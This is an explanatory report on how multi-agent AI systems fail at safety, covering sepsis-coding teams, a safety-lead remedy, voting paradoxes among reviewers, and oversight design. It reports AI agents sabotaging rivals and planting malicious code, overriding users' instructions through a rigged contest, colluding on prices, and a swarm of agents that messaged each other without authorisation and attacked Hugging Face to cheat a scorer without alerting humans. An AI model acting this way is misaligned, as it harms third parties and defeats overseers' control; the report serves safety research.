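Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility, which Shen and colleagues had already suspected. In a coding team, the coders may never run the finished program on real records, so they never see the missed cases. Or a coder may see them and do nothing because the cause is in somebody else's module. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work uninvited can also do damage.

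To measure this, the researchers had Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run and mark whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered harm or tried to fix it. Testing counted only if an agent ran the whole program on real records and looked at its predictions, so reading a colleague's report was not enough. Going over budget did not count as harm. Sonnet also marked whether an agent had deflected the problem, by saying somebody else should fix it, or rationalised it, by arguing that it needed no fix. Some agents saw the harm and signed off their own work without comment.

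Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the sepsis program less often than lone agents did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they found it. Averaged over the five models, at least one agent discovered harm in 27% of the standard team's runs. Nine agents would reach that rate if each independently had only a 3.4% chance of discovering harm, since 1 − (1 − 0.034)⁹ ≈ 0.27.

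These marks depend on a model's reading of other models' transcripts. The annotator had to back every positive mark with a quotation and leave the mark at zero when the evidence was ambiguous. But it was told in advance how many sepsis cases the finished program had missed. That could have led it to read an ambiguous edit as a fix in a successful run and as routine work in a failed one, which would exaggerate the link between fixing and safety.

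The strict test for a composition failure is hard to apply here because no program could meet both goals. Agents working alone also missed sepsis cases, so the gap is best described as a failure that integration makes worse.

### How much do the missing checks explain?

If teams do worse only because they check less, a team and a lone agent with the same record of testing, discovering and fixing should score the same. Srinivasan and colleagues examined this with a mediation analysis, a way of estimating how much of one factor's effect passes through another. They fitted a regression to 1,054 sepsis runs. In simplified form it is

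safety score = model average + b × S + c₁T + c₂D + c₃F

S is 1 for a lone agent and 0 for the standard team. T is 1 if any agent in the run tested the program, D is 1 if any discovered harm, and F is 1 if any attempted a fix. Without T, D and F, b is 0.241, so lone agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than the standard teams' programs did. With all three, b falls to 0.039, too small to distinguish from zero. The three behaviours therefore account for (0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 = 84% of the lone agent's advantage.

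Attempts to fix harm make the largest difference. Adding testing to the regression lowers b to 0.184, adding discovery lowers it to 0.168, and adding fixes lowers it to 0.039. The estimated effects are +0.096 for testing, −0.176 for discovery and +0.358 for an attempted fix. The effect of discovery is negative because a program has to be harmful before anyone can discover the harm. A run in which an agent tested the program, found harm and left it alone would score about 8 points lower than a run with no test. If the agent also attempted a fix, the run would score about 28 points higher than a run with no test.

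The 84% does not prove that more checking would close most of the gap. The researchers randomly assigned each run to a lone agent or a team, so the set-up caused the gap, but they did not assign which runs would include a test. A lone agent has the 95% goal in its context while it writes every part of the program, which might lead it both to test more and to write more cautious code. The regression's estimate of the effect of testing would then include some of the benefit of that caution.

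The explanation is much weaker for the news recommender. There, the same adjustment reduced the lone agent's average advantage only from 12.4 points to 10.4, or by 16%, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The estimates were more precise than those for sepsis, so a shortage of data is not the reason. Agents in the standard team discovered misinformation in only about 7% of runs on average. Mythos Preview's teams never discovered any, yet they came closest to matching their lone agents. Most of the recommender gap must have another cause, perhaps the choices that agents make when they first design the modules.

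### What human bystanders do

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the speakers, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before the voice fell silent. The share was 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four others were. Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right, so indifference does not explain their inaction well.

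Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders may not help because they share the responsibility, share any blame, and can assume that somebody else is already acting. The last reason applies most easily to the coders, who could not ask one another whether anyone had tested the program.

Later research has challenged the popular conclusion that a crowd leaves victims without help. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. This doesn't contradict the original experiment, which measured what each individual did. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping, and they act independently, the chance that at least one helps is

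1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%

That is almost the same as the 85% for a single bystander, although Darley and Latané calculated that help from the larger group would come more slowly. *The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), confirmed that individuals help less when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders were not strangers.

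For the coding teams, Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent in the run had checked the program. Human crowds do well on this group-level measure, but the Mythos Preview teams did worse than a lone agent on sepsis. Each agent in a team was less likely to check, and the eight extra agents did not make up for that. One likely reason is that everyone in the street can see a fight, whereas the missed sepsis cases stay hidden until an agent runs the program. Another is that the 84% calculation assumes the agents decide independently, whereas copies of one model will tend to skip the same check.

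*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) uses "bystander effect" to describe models that reason less independently under simulated social pressure. This is closer to conformity than to a failure to check the system, and a team could have either problem without the other.

### Chat, review and a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues changed the standard team in several ways to see what would bring its safety back to the lone agent's level. The table shows the average gain in safety over the standard team, in percentage points, for the changes they included in the mediation analysis.

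| Set-up | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Lone agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The group chat let all nine agents report problems and ask questions, such as who was testing the program, but it didn't ensure that any of them would. Darley and Latané had suggested that communication might counteract diffusion of responsibility, and for some models it did. On the sepsis task, the chat raised the score of Mythos Preview's teams by 54 points, closing most of their gap, and that of Opus 4.7's teams by 16. Opus 4.6's teams gained nothing.

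Review was no more reliable. In three separate arrangements, each coder had to get its module approved by a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the project manager. In a second version of each arrangement, reviewers were also told to test whether the module harmed the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap on either task. A likely weakness is that each reviewer is still responsible for only one module, so every module can pass while the combination misses half the patients. Reviewers may also have to assess a module before the rest of the program exists.

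The sepsis gap also remained when every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any safety problem it observed, whichever module it came from. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that coders ignored the problem only because their instructions confined them to one module. The result fits diffusion of responsibility better, since an agent that shares a duty with seven others can leave it to them. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager also failed. That rule helps only after a coder has noticed something wrong, and the manager could not edit the files itself.

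The safety lead was one of the eight coders, and the manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program. This addresses both points at which responsibility lapses, because the lead's own task is to test the whole program and it can change any file to fix what it finds. On sepsis, 76% of the lead's benefit came from testing the program and from discovering and fixing problems.

In a close human parallel, *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Moriarty, 1975) describes staged thefts of a radio from a beach blanket. People who had agreed to watch the owner's belongings were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to stop it. The lead's assignment seems to affect both attention and action in the same way.

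However, a lead was not enough on some tasks. It added only 1.5 points on the recommender task, and Opus 4.1's teams scored about 6 points lower with a lead than without one.

Before dividing the work, the manager wrote the safety document, which set out the safety requirements of the whole system, and every coder received a copy. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the sepsis program or discovered harm, and those behaviours explained only 6% of its benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules. For Mythos Preview, the document alone raised the sepsis score by 54 points, as much as the group chat did, but not by prompting more checks. A team can evidently reach similar safety by checking its product or by building it more carefully from the start. This is another reason not to treat the 84% as the share of the gap that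 only checking could remove.

Using the lead and the document together produced the largest average gain on both tasks, as one would expect if they work in different ways. On the sepsis task, the combination also brought the worst tenth of runs back into the lone agents' range, which matters because an operator may deploy the result of a single run. On the recommender task, it closed about two-thirds of the average gap, and Opus 4.6's teams remained 8 points behind its lone agents.

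The goals in these experiments conflict, so improving safety makes other goals harder to meet. With the lead and the document, teams of Mythos Preview agents caught 25 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than lone Mythos Preview agents did. But each additional patient the program treats raises the average cost by $35, so the teams moved further from the budget.

### Why a safety lead needs authority

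The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how checking can fail even in an organisation with many checkers. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had suffered damage on earlier flights. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, one type of joint had only one O-ring problem in the shuttle's first nine flights, but had problems on more than half the missions from the tenth onwards. Nobody analysed the trend. Engineers and managers held a teleconference about the O-rings on the evening before the launch, but nobody thought to invite a safety representative.

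In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for the causes of the disaster in the organisation rather than in individual carelessness. She described how knowledge stayed within separate groups and how people came to accept unwanted test results, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". In a later chapter for NASA (2006), she explained that each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. NASA's formal reviews before each launch were meant to challenge such judgements, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information and ended up endorsing the engineers' judgements. A reviewer in a coding team who reads a coder's report without running the program similarly depends on the coder for information.

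NASA already had safety staff, but many reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. After the accident, the commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over all the others. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Vaughan counts this among the reasons a similar failure destroyed the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The safety lead in the coding team had the power these offices lacked, since it could test the product and change any part of it without asking.

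In other respects, *Challenger* is a poor match for the sepsis teams. Engineers had seen the danger and recommended against launching in the cold, so the failure was in how their warning was handled. That is more like the consultancy teams that ignored colleagues who raised ethical objections. Normalisation of deviance also took years to develop at NASA, whereas the sepsis and recommender experiments tested teams on separate, self-contained jobs.

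In the consultancy, Srinivasan and colleagues also tried adding an ethics lead who stood outside the chain of delegation and had explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than lone agents, and adding a safety document raised their scores further. Opus 4.7's teams also did worse than its lone agents in some conditions, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 points lower on a seven-point scale when the prompts put business first. The other three models had smaller gaps between teams and lone agents, so a lead had less to restore.

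All of these teams and their lead agents ran on Claude models. The GPT models in the earlier study showed no consistent gap between teams and lone agents, and nobody yet knows whether a safety lead would help them. A lead that runs on the same model as the coders may also miss the same problems they do, and finding the remaining harm would then take a different model or monitoring from outside the team.

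## How goals conflict, spread and combine across components

The safety lead in the coding experiments took charge of a goal that the operator had set for the whole program. In other systems, the components have different goals, pick up new ones from each other, or together pursue something that nobody asked for. Anthropic produced a simple case of the last kind with three to eight agents that sold the same product. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise only its own profit, but together they behaved like a single monopolist. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

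Whether the group itself had the goal of high prices affects how a developer would repair the system. If the goal belongs to the individual components, the developer should change their training or instructions. If it comes from the way the components are joined, new components may behave the same way.

### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups have beliefs and goals of their own. In *Q&A*, an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), List says that any agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on the environment in pursuit of them. A company can meet all three conditions, since it keeps accounts, adopts plans and signs contracts. A crowd flowing through a public square does not become an agent merely by forming patterns that no member intends.

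A coding team with a shared task list, an objective and tools might also qualify. The sellers who had only the public listings are a weaker case, because they had no shared plan and each seller's pursuit of its own profit is enough to explain the prices.

List and Pettit draw on a puzzle about voting for their best answer to the common objection that a group's beliefs and goals are only a metaphor for what its members think and do.

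### Three reviewers and one plan

Suppose three reviewing models check a coding agent's plan to move the web shop's customer records to a cheaper storage service. The plan should go ahead only if it is effective and within company policy.

| Reviewer | Effective? | Within policy? | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

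The majority verdicts contradict each other even though each reviewer is consistent. Most reviewers find the plan effective and most find it within policy, but most reject the conclusion that follows from both, that the plan should be carried out. If the scaffold stores all three verdicts, a component that reads only the first two will carry out the plan, and one that reads the third will stop it.

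In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a cleverer way of counting votes cannot solve this. They asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent answers that the reviewers might give.
- It gives every reviewer equal weight.
- It settles each question using only the reviewers' answers to that question, and treats all questions alike.
- It answers every question, and its answers are consistent.

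No rule meets all four once the questions include two independent ones and their combination. For three reviewers, the proof starts from equal weight and equal treatment, which mean that the rule can depend only on how many reviewers accept a statement. If the rule adopts any statement that two of the three accept, the system adopts "effective" and "within policy" but also "not both", which B and C accept, so it contradicts itself. If the rule doesn't adopt such statements, it cannot adopt "effective", so it has to adopt "not effective", which only C accepts. It must then also adopt the other statements with one supporter, including A's view that the plan is both effective and within policy, which contradicts "not effective".

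Each way of avoiding the dilemma gives up one of the conditions. The system can vote on effectiveness and policy and derive the verdict from the results, which treats those two questions as more basic than the verdict. It would then approve the plan, although two of the three reviewers would have rejected it. If the reviewers vote only on the verdict, the system rejects the plan without an agreed reason. A designer could also give one reviewer the final say, or adopt only statements that more than two-thirds of the reviewers accept. With three reviewers, that requires unanimity, so many questions would go undecided. The dilemma also disappears if the reviewers never disagree in this pattern. Copies of one model may rarely do so, but reviewers that always agree add little to a single reviewer.

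Whether a safety check takes votes on the premises or on the verdict affects how often it approves good and bad plans. Suppose three reviewers judge whether a plan is effective and whether it follows the policy. Each answers each question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Voting on the premises approves a good plan about 80% of the time and an effective plan that breaks the policy about 9% of the time. Voting on the verdict approves them about 70% and 7% of the time. When approval requires two conditions, premise voting approves a plan at least as often as verdict voting, because a majority that finds both conditions met is also a majority for each. If an alarm requires two conditions, premise voting is more cautious for the same reason, since it sounds the alarm at least as often.

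Suppose the plan must also be reversible, and each reviewer answers "no" to only one of the three questions, with no two reviewers rejecting the same one. Every question then passes by two votes to one, so premise voting approves a plan that all three reviewers would reject. A developer who tested each reviewer alone would see it reject the plan every time. This is the kind of case List and Pettit mean when they say that a group's attitudes can differ from its members'.

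### Is the system's goal only shorthand?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the system believes or wants anything. On this view, the three sets of answers and the designer's voting rule fully explain the approval, without any need for a group mind.

The economist Luis Garicano thinks an observer may describe a group of agents as if it had aims whenever that description predicts what the group does, without settling whether it really has them. In *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization*, Garicano (2026) borrows Milton Friedman's example of a billiard player who solves no equations but plays as if he did, so physics can still predict his shots.

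Describing a team as having a goal seems useful for predicting what it will do, but less useful for fixing it. If a team building a news recommender measures only page views, "the team is after views" still predicts its behaviour well after the operator replaces some of the coders. But to change the outcome, the operator needs to know that nobody measures misinformation, which the description leaves out.

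List has a practical reason for taking group agents seriously. When a company causes harm and no employee is to blame, the law can still make the company pay. He warns that without some counterpart for AI systems, nobody may be answerable for some harms, as with an avalanche. A company has assets to lose, but he leaves open what a sanction against an AI system would be.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

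The components described so far worked on the same question, even if their answers differed. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which the components' instructions could not all be carried out. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model were told to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different target language. The copies were not told about each other at first. The researchers let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model. They based the set-up on behaviour they had seen in real use.

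All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage their rivals while protecting their own work. Agents locked each other out of the shared machine, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended: one agent won by force, usually by shutting the others out; all but one gave up (passivity); all three agreed on a resolution (a truce); or the conflict stayed unsettled. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled, with dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached some settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce.

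The truce rate describes how episodes ended, so it doesn't capture the force some agents used beforehand. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that its Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, and that more capable models can take forceful actions faster.

In many of the truces, the agents realised that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to compare how well the program ran in each of the three languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned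 their users' instructions. This kind of contest stops the sabotage but takes the decision away from the people who gave the instructions, much as the two advertising agents bypassed a manager whom each would have obeyed alone.

The literature on modular minds suggested that parts with no common way to settle a conflict would follow the strongest consideration instead of the best one. The episodes that ended by force fit this well, because the program ended up in the language of whichever agent took control, regardless of its merits. The truces fit less well, because the agents had no arbiter until they set one up. Unlike disgust and appetite, three copies of a general model can negotiate, since each can work out what the others are trying to do, and the newest model nearly always did so.

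A single agent with all three instructions could have seen the contradiction before it wrote any code, so dividing the instructions made the fight possible. The sabotage is still not a composition failure, because it breaches the standards of conduct that Anthropic trains into each copy.

Appointing an arbiter may resolve such conflicts, depending on what the arbiter can do. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated groups whose members had incompatible requirements. A moderator that only summarised the discussion could not break the deadlock. But authority also caused problems. When one agent had a mark of high status, agents further down the line dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's view. In other groups, repeated discussion weakened a moderator's initial opposition to the majority.

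### Agents that answer to different people

The three copies in Anthropic's experiment could not all succeed, but agents with different users often get in each other's way even when they all could. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of programming requests, each pair as if from two developers who had not spoken. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and the other wants an option for descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line. Each version works alone, but the two fail when combined. Anyone who had seen both requests could easily write a version that satisfies both.

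The table gives the share of pairs in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both developers.

| Type of request | One agent with both requests | Two agents unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Both change the same code in incompatible ways | 62% | 16% |
| Each needs the other's part to fit | 86% | 57% |

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents usually wrote about the right subject, but then read the messages too late, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

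These developers were not rivals, so one agent could serve both. Comparing that agent with the pair of agents shows how much of the loss comes from separating the requests. The single agent still failed on 38% of the first type, which limits what better coordination alone could achieve.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in everyday tasks. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Depending on the model and setting, agents stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

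The effective remedies also varied. A team leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results for the shared budget. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again. Most of these agents lacked information about what the other users wanted, or had it and did not use it. They were not pursuing hostile goals.

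### How an unassigned goal spread

In July 2026, a goal that no human had assigned spread through a large group of agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had given each agent a separate task and intended it to work alone. Instead, the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describe the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

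Most of the trouble started with tasks that the agents could not do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for help and came across messages from other stuck agents. METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

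The agents' goals changed as they talked. Agents that each began with one piece of software to exploit started working together to find a general way to make the automatic scorer accept a cheated answer. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. To help the others learn, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts. The effort was wasted because the agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include.

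METR had a model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
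| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

By these labels, which METR did not check in detail, most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with a problem they already had, and only a minority mentioned other agents' wishes or orders. But stated reasons may understate social influence. One agent accepted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it lacked permission, then treated a third agent's "GO" and six-minute deadline as authorisation. A message from a peer has no more authority than a web page, so treating it as permission is the same confusion that makes prompt injection work.

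Agents could also restrain each other. One agent asked the group whether it might e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another refused on ethical grounds. A few agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and left. But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, which resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the coding teams.

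It is unclear whether contact with the group made these agents behave worse or whether badly behaved agents were the ones that found the group. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. "Peers doing it" may have been an excuse for something the agent was inclined to do anyway. The technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary describes some evidence of that inclination. Two months earlier, an agent in training had used somebody's exposed Hugging Face login just to look for a missing file. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the peers' messages from a transcript and rerun the agent from that point, much as Anthropic edited the records of its own cybersecurity incidents.

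By the novelty test, the incident is an old failure that integration made much worse. The agents breached their own specifications, and models working alone also cheat on tests. But METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

Garicano sees this as a standard problem of organisations. An employer can give each worker the right incentives and still lose control, because workers can make private deals, such as clocking out for one another. He concludes that developers should ask whether any deal would leave a group of agents better off than following the rules. This explains why agents with impossible tasks had little to lose by cheating, but it explains less well how agents treated each other. METR found very few explicit trades and saw none of the free-riding expected of self-interested agents. Agents mostly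 gave away what they had learned, sometimes noting that doing so would not help them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes the general risk that help can benefit the agent that receives it but harm the system as a whole.

The agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and at first sight they met List's conditions. They kept a shared record, pursued a common project and acted on the world. OpenAI cautions that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", since agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. The most suggestive evidence for a group goal is that the goal seemed to outlive the agents. OpenAI wiped their first message board in early July without understanding its importance, and within days new agents had built another. But the new agents ran on a model that had been in training while the first board was in use, and what the model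 had learned can explain the second board without a group goal.

### Does training as a sub-agent teach deference?

OpenAI trains its models to delegate parts of a task to sub-agents and to communicate with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that the unofficial messages began as a generalisation from this training, which rewards working with other agents. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a channel during training, which then reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

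That explanation covers why the agents talked to each other, but not why they obeyed each other. Anderson writes that OpenAI also believes training models to work under a coordinator played an important role in making them defer to other agents. In its two reports, OpenAI says more cautiously that messages from peers led models away from their goals and that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with. METR's investigation did not cover training. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists rival explanations from commentators, including altruism and a policy of cooperating that each agent expects its copies to share.

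The idea is plausible, because a good sub-agent accepts an assignment from another agent without asking whether a human approved it. It also fits with *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026), which reports that lower-status agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. Neither point shows that sub-agent training caused the deference in July. A direct test would compare otherwise identical versions of a model with and without that training, and count how often each drops its own task when a peer asks.

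Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across runs without permission in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though Anderson considers that case less serious. He suspects that Anthropic trains its models as sub-agents in a similar way, and says that confirming this would help show how readily the behaviour arises. He would be less worried by a narrow cause, such as sub-agent training, than by a general strategy that models discover for themselves.

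OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. This could make the models too distrustful. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, along with other training for business tasks, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. An agent that never defers may also spend four hours fighting over a programming language, although one that defers too easily can join somebody else's attack.

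The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence about systems built from specialised components. Nearly all the agents ran on one research model or on GPT-5.6 Sol, so an argument that persuaded one agent was likely to persuade the next. The agents divided up the work, but nobody had built them for different jobs. Some specialised components, such as a calculator or a retrieval store, cannot adopt another agent's project at all. The closest match among deployed systems is a team of sub-agents that share a model and can write to the same place.

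OpenAI had also switched off several protections for the test, including the instructions and software that surround its models in public products. It later measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during the same kind of task, and found that restoring the instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The model and its skills were the same in both conditions, so most of the difference came from this scaffold.

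## Overseeing a system made of many components

METR could work out why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because the agents had written their messages and much of their reasoning in ordinary language. Some researchers think dividing an AI system into parts generally makes it easier to oversee, because the parts exchange text that people can read, each has a limited job, and a developer can test or replace one without rebuilding the rest. In the compaction experiments, for example, Chen traced much of the rule-breaking to the summariser by swapping the model that wrote the summaries.

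### The case for building AI from readable parts

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, contrasts two designs for an AI that takes on a large project, such as building a factory or developing a drug. In the first, a single agent holds the goal, makes the plan and carries it out, and its plan may exist only in its internal computation. In the second, which he calls an open agency, the work passes through separate roles:

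- People give the goal as a prompt to several models, and each proposes plans.
- Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use their comments to choose one.
- Different agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines.
- Independent monitors assess the results, so that people can revise the plan.

The planner has little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own, because it proposes plans but doesn't carry them out, and most of its proposals are thrown away. It also has to write each plan clearly enough for another component to follow. Drexler adds that people can reject a badly explained plan. None of this requires weak models, since the same very capable model could fill every role.

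Readers who commented on the essay objected that these benefits belong to the parts rather than to the whole system. One argued that a system of well-behaved components could drift into harmful behaviour, just as good people can make up a harmful corporation. Corporations and ant colonies are also hard to redirect, so building a system from parts does not guarantee that its goals can be changed. The same reader argued that interpreting the whole takes extra work even when every part is interpretable, and that a readable plan may still be deceptive, so somebody also needs to examine the computation that produced it. Budgets and deadlines can be imposed on a single agent too.

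Another reader defended the design by arguing that if ten or twenty models answer the same question, one that lies will disagree with the others, and the disagreement will stay in a log where people can find it. Comparing answers is a good way to catch a single deceptive model, but it is less effective at catching a mistake that all the models share, which is likely when they are copies.

Another comment on Drexler's essay is that choosing among plans gives people little control over their details. Picking one of N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits about what the chooser wants. That is 3 bits for eight plans and about 32 for four billion, whereas a detailed plan takes up thousands of bytes, so nearly all the details come from the planner. People can exert more control by editing a plan or sending it back with comments, so the human role has to include more than selection.

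A related design, the language-model cognitive architecture, borrows its layout from theories of the human mind. The scaffold gives a central language model tools, a memory of past events, and an executive process that sets subgoals and reviews progress. Because the system does most of its extended reasoning in English, its developer can write ethical goals in plain words and have it ask a person about any plan that might violate them. Supporters admit that the written reasoning may not match the computation behind it, and that developers may replace English with a more efficient format that people cannot read.

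Many of today's agents have roughly this layout, and their written reasoning is useful but not always reliable. After the PyPI incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning helped Anthropic reconstruct what the model had done. But someone who read only that reasoning at the time could have been misled along with the model.

### Where an agent's goals come from

The argument for readable parts is strongest if the scaffold, not the model, makes the system an agent. A model trained only to predict text does not pursue a project from one day to the next. A developer can turn it into an agent by writing a scaffold that gives it a goal, prompts it for a plan and feeds each step back to it. The goal is then a line of text that anyone with access can read and change. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the model's weights by rewarding it for completing tasks. The resulting goals are hard to inspect,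 and they may match what was rewarded only under training conditions. Some researchers therefore recommend putting as much agency as possible into the scaffold and using fine-tuning for qualities such as honesty.

The industry has not followed this advice. In August 2026 the Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report on teams of agents by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The report explains that today's agents owe much of their ability to training that rewards planning and tool use. A scaffold alone does not make a competent agent.

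The Hugging Face incident provides evidence for both sides. OpenAI attributes the unofficial messages to the models' training, a cause nobody could have discovered by reading the scaffold. But restoring the usual scaffold made such attacks far rarer. Developers can therefore greatly change an agent's behaviour through the scaffold, even if they can't learn everything about the agent's goals by reading it.

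### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

If readable messages make a divided system easy to oversee, somebody who reads the record of a failed run should be able to find the agent that caused the failure and the step where it happened. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents and had three experts mark the decisive error in each. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success:

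Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Here τ is the run as it happened, τ′ is the run with that one action corrected, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If a run contained several decisive errors, the experts marked the earliest.

The work was slow even for experts, who spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases.

GPT-4o did much worse. When given the whole record at once, it identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. It identified the right step more often when given one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step. In the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps, it almost never identified the right step.

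Newer models do better, but none is reliable. The table gives the best results from four studies. The studies used different records, so only the first three rows are closely comparable, and even those use different subsets of one benchmark.

| Records | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's benchmark, GPT-4o (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Same benchmark, short records, newer models (2026) | 66.7% | 52.4% |
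| Same benchmark, long records, newer models (2026) | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Full records, including what each agent received (2026) | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Long runs by single agents (2026) | – | 32.3% |

The second and third rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent in both sets of records, while other models were slightly better at finding the step. The percentages imply only 28 long records, so 39.3% means 11 correct answers, and small differences between models mean little.

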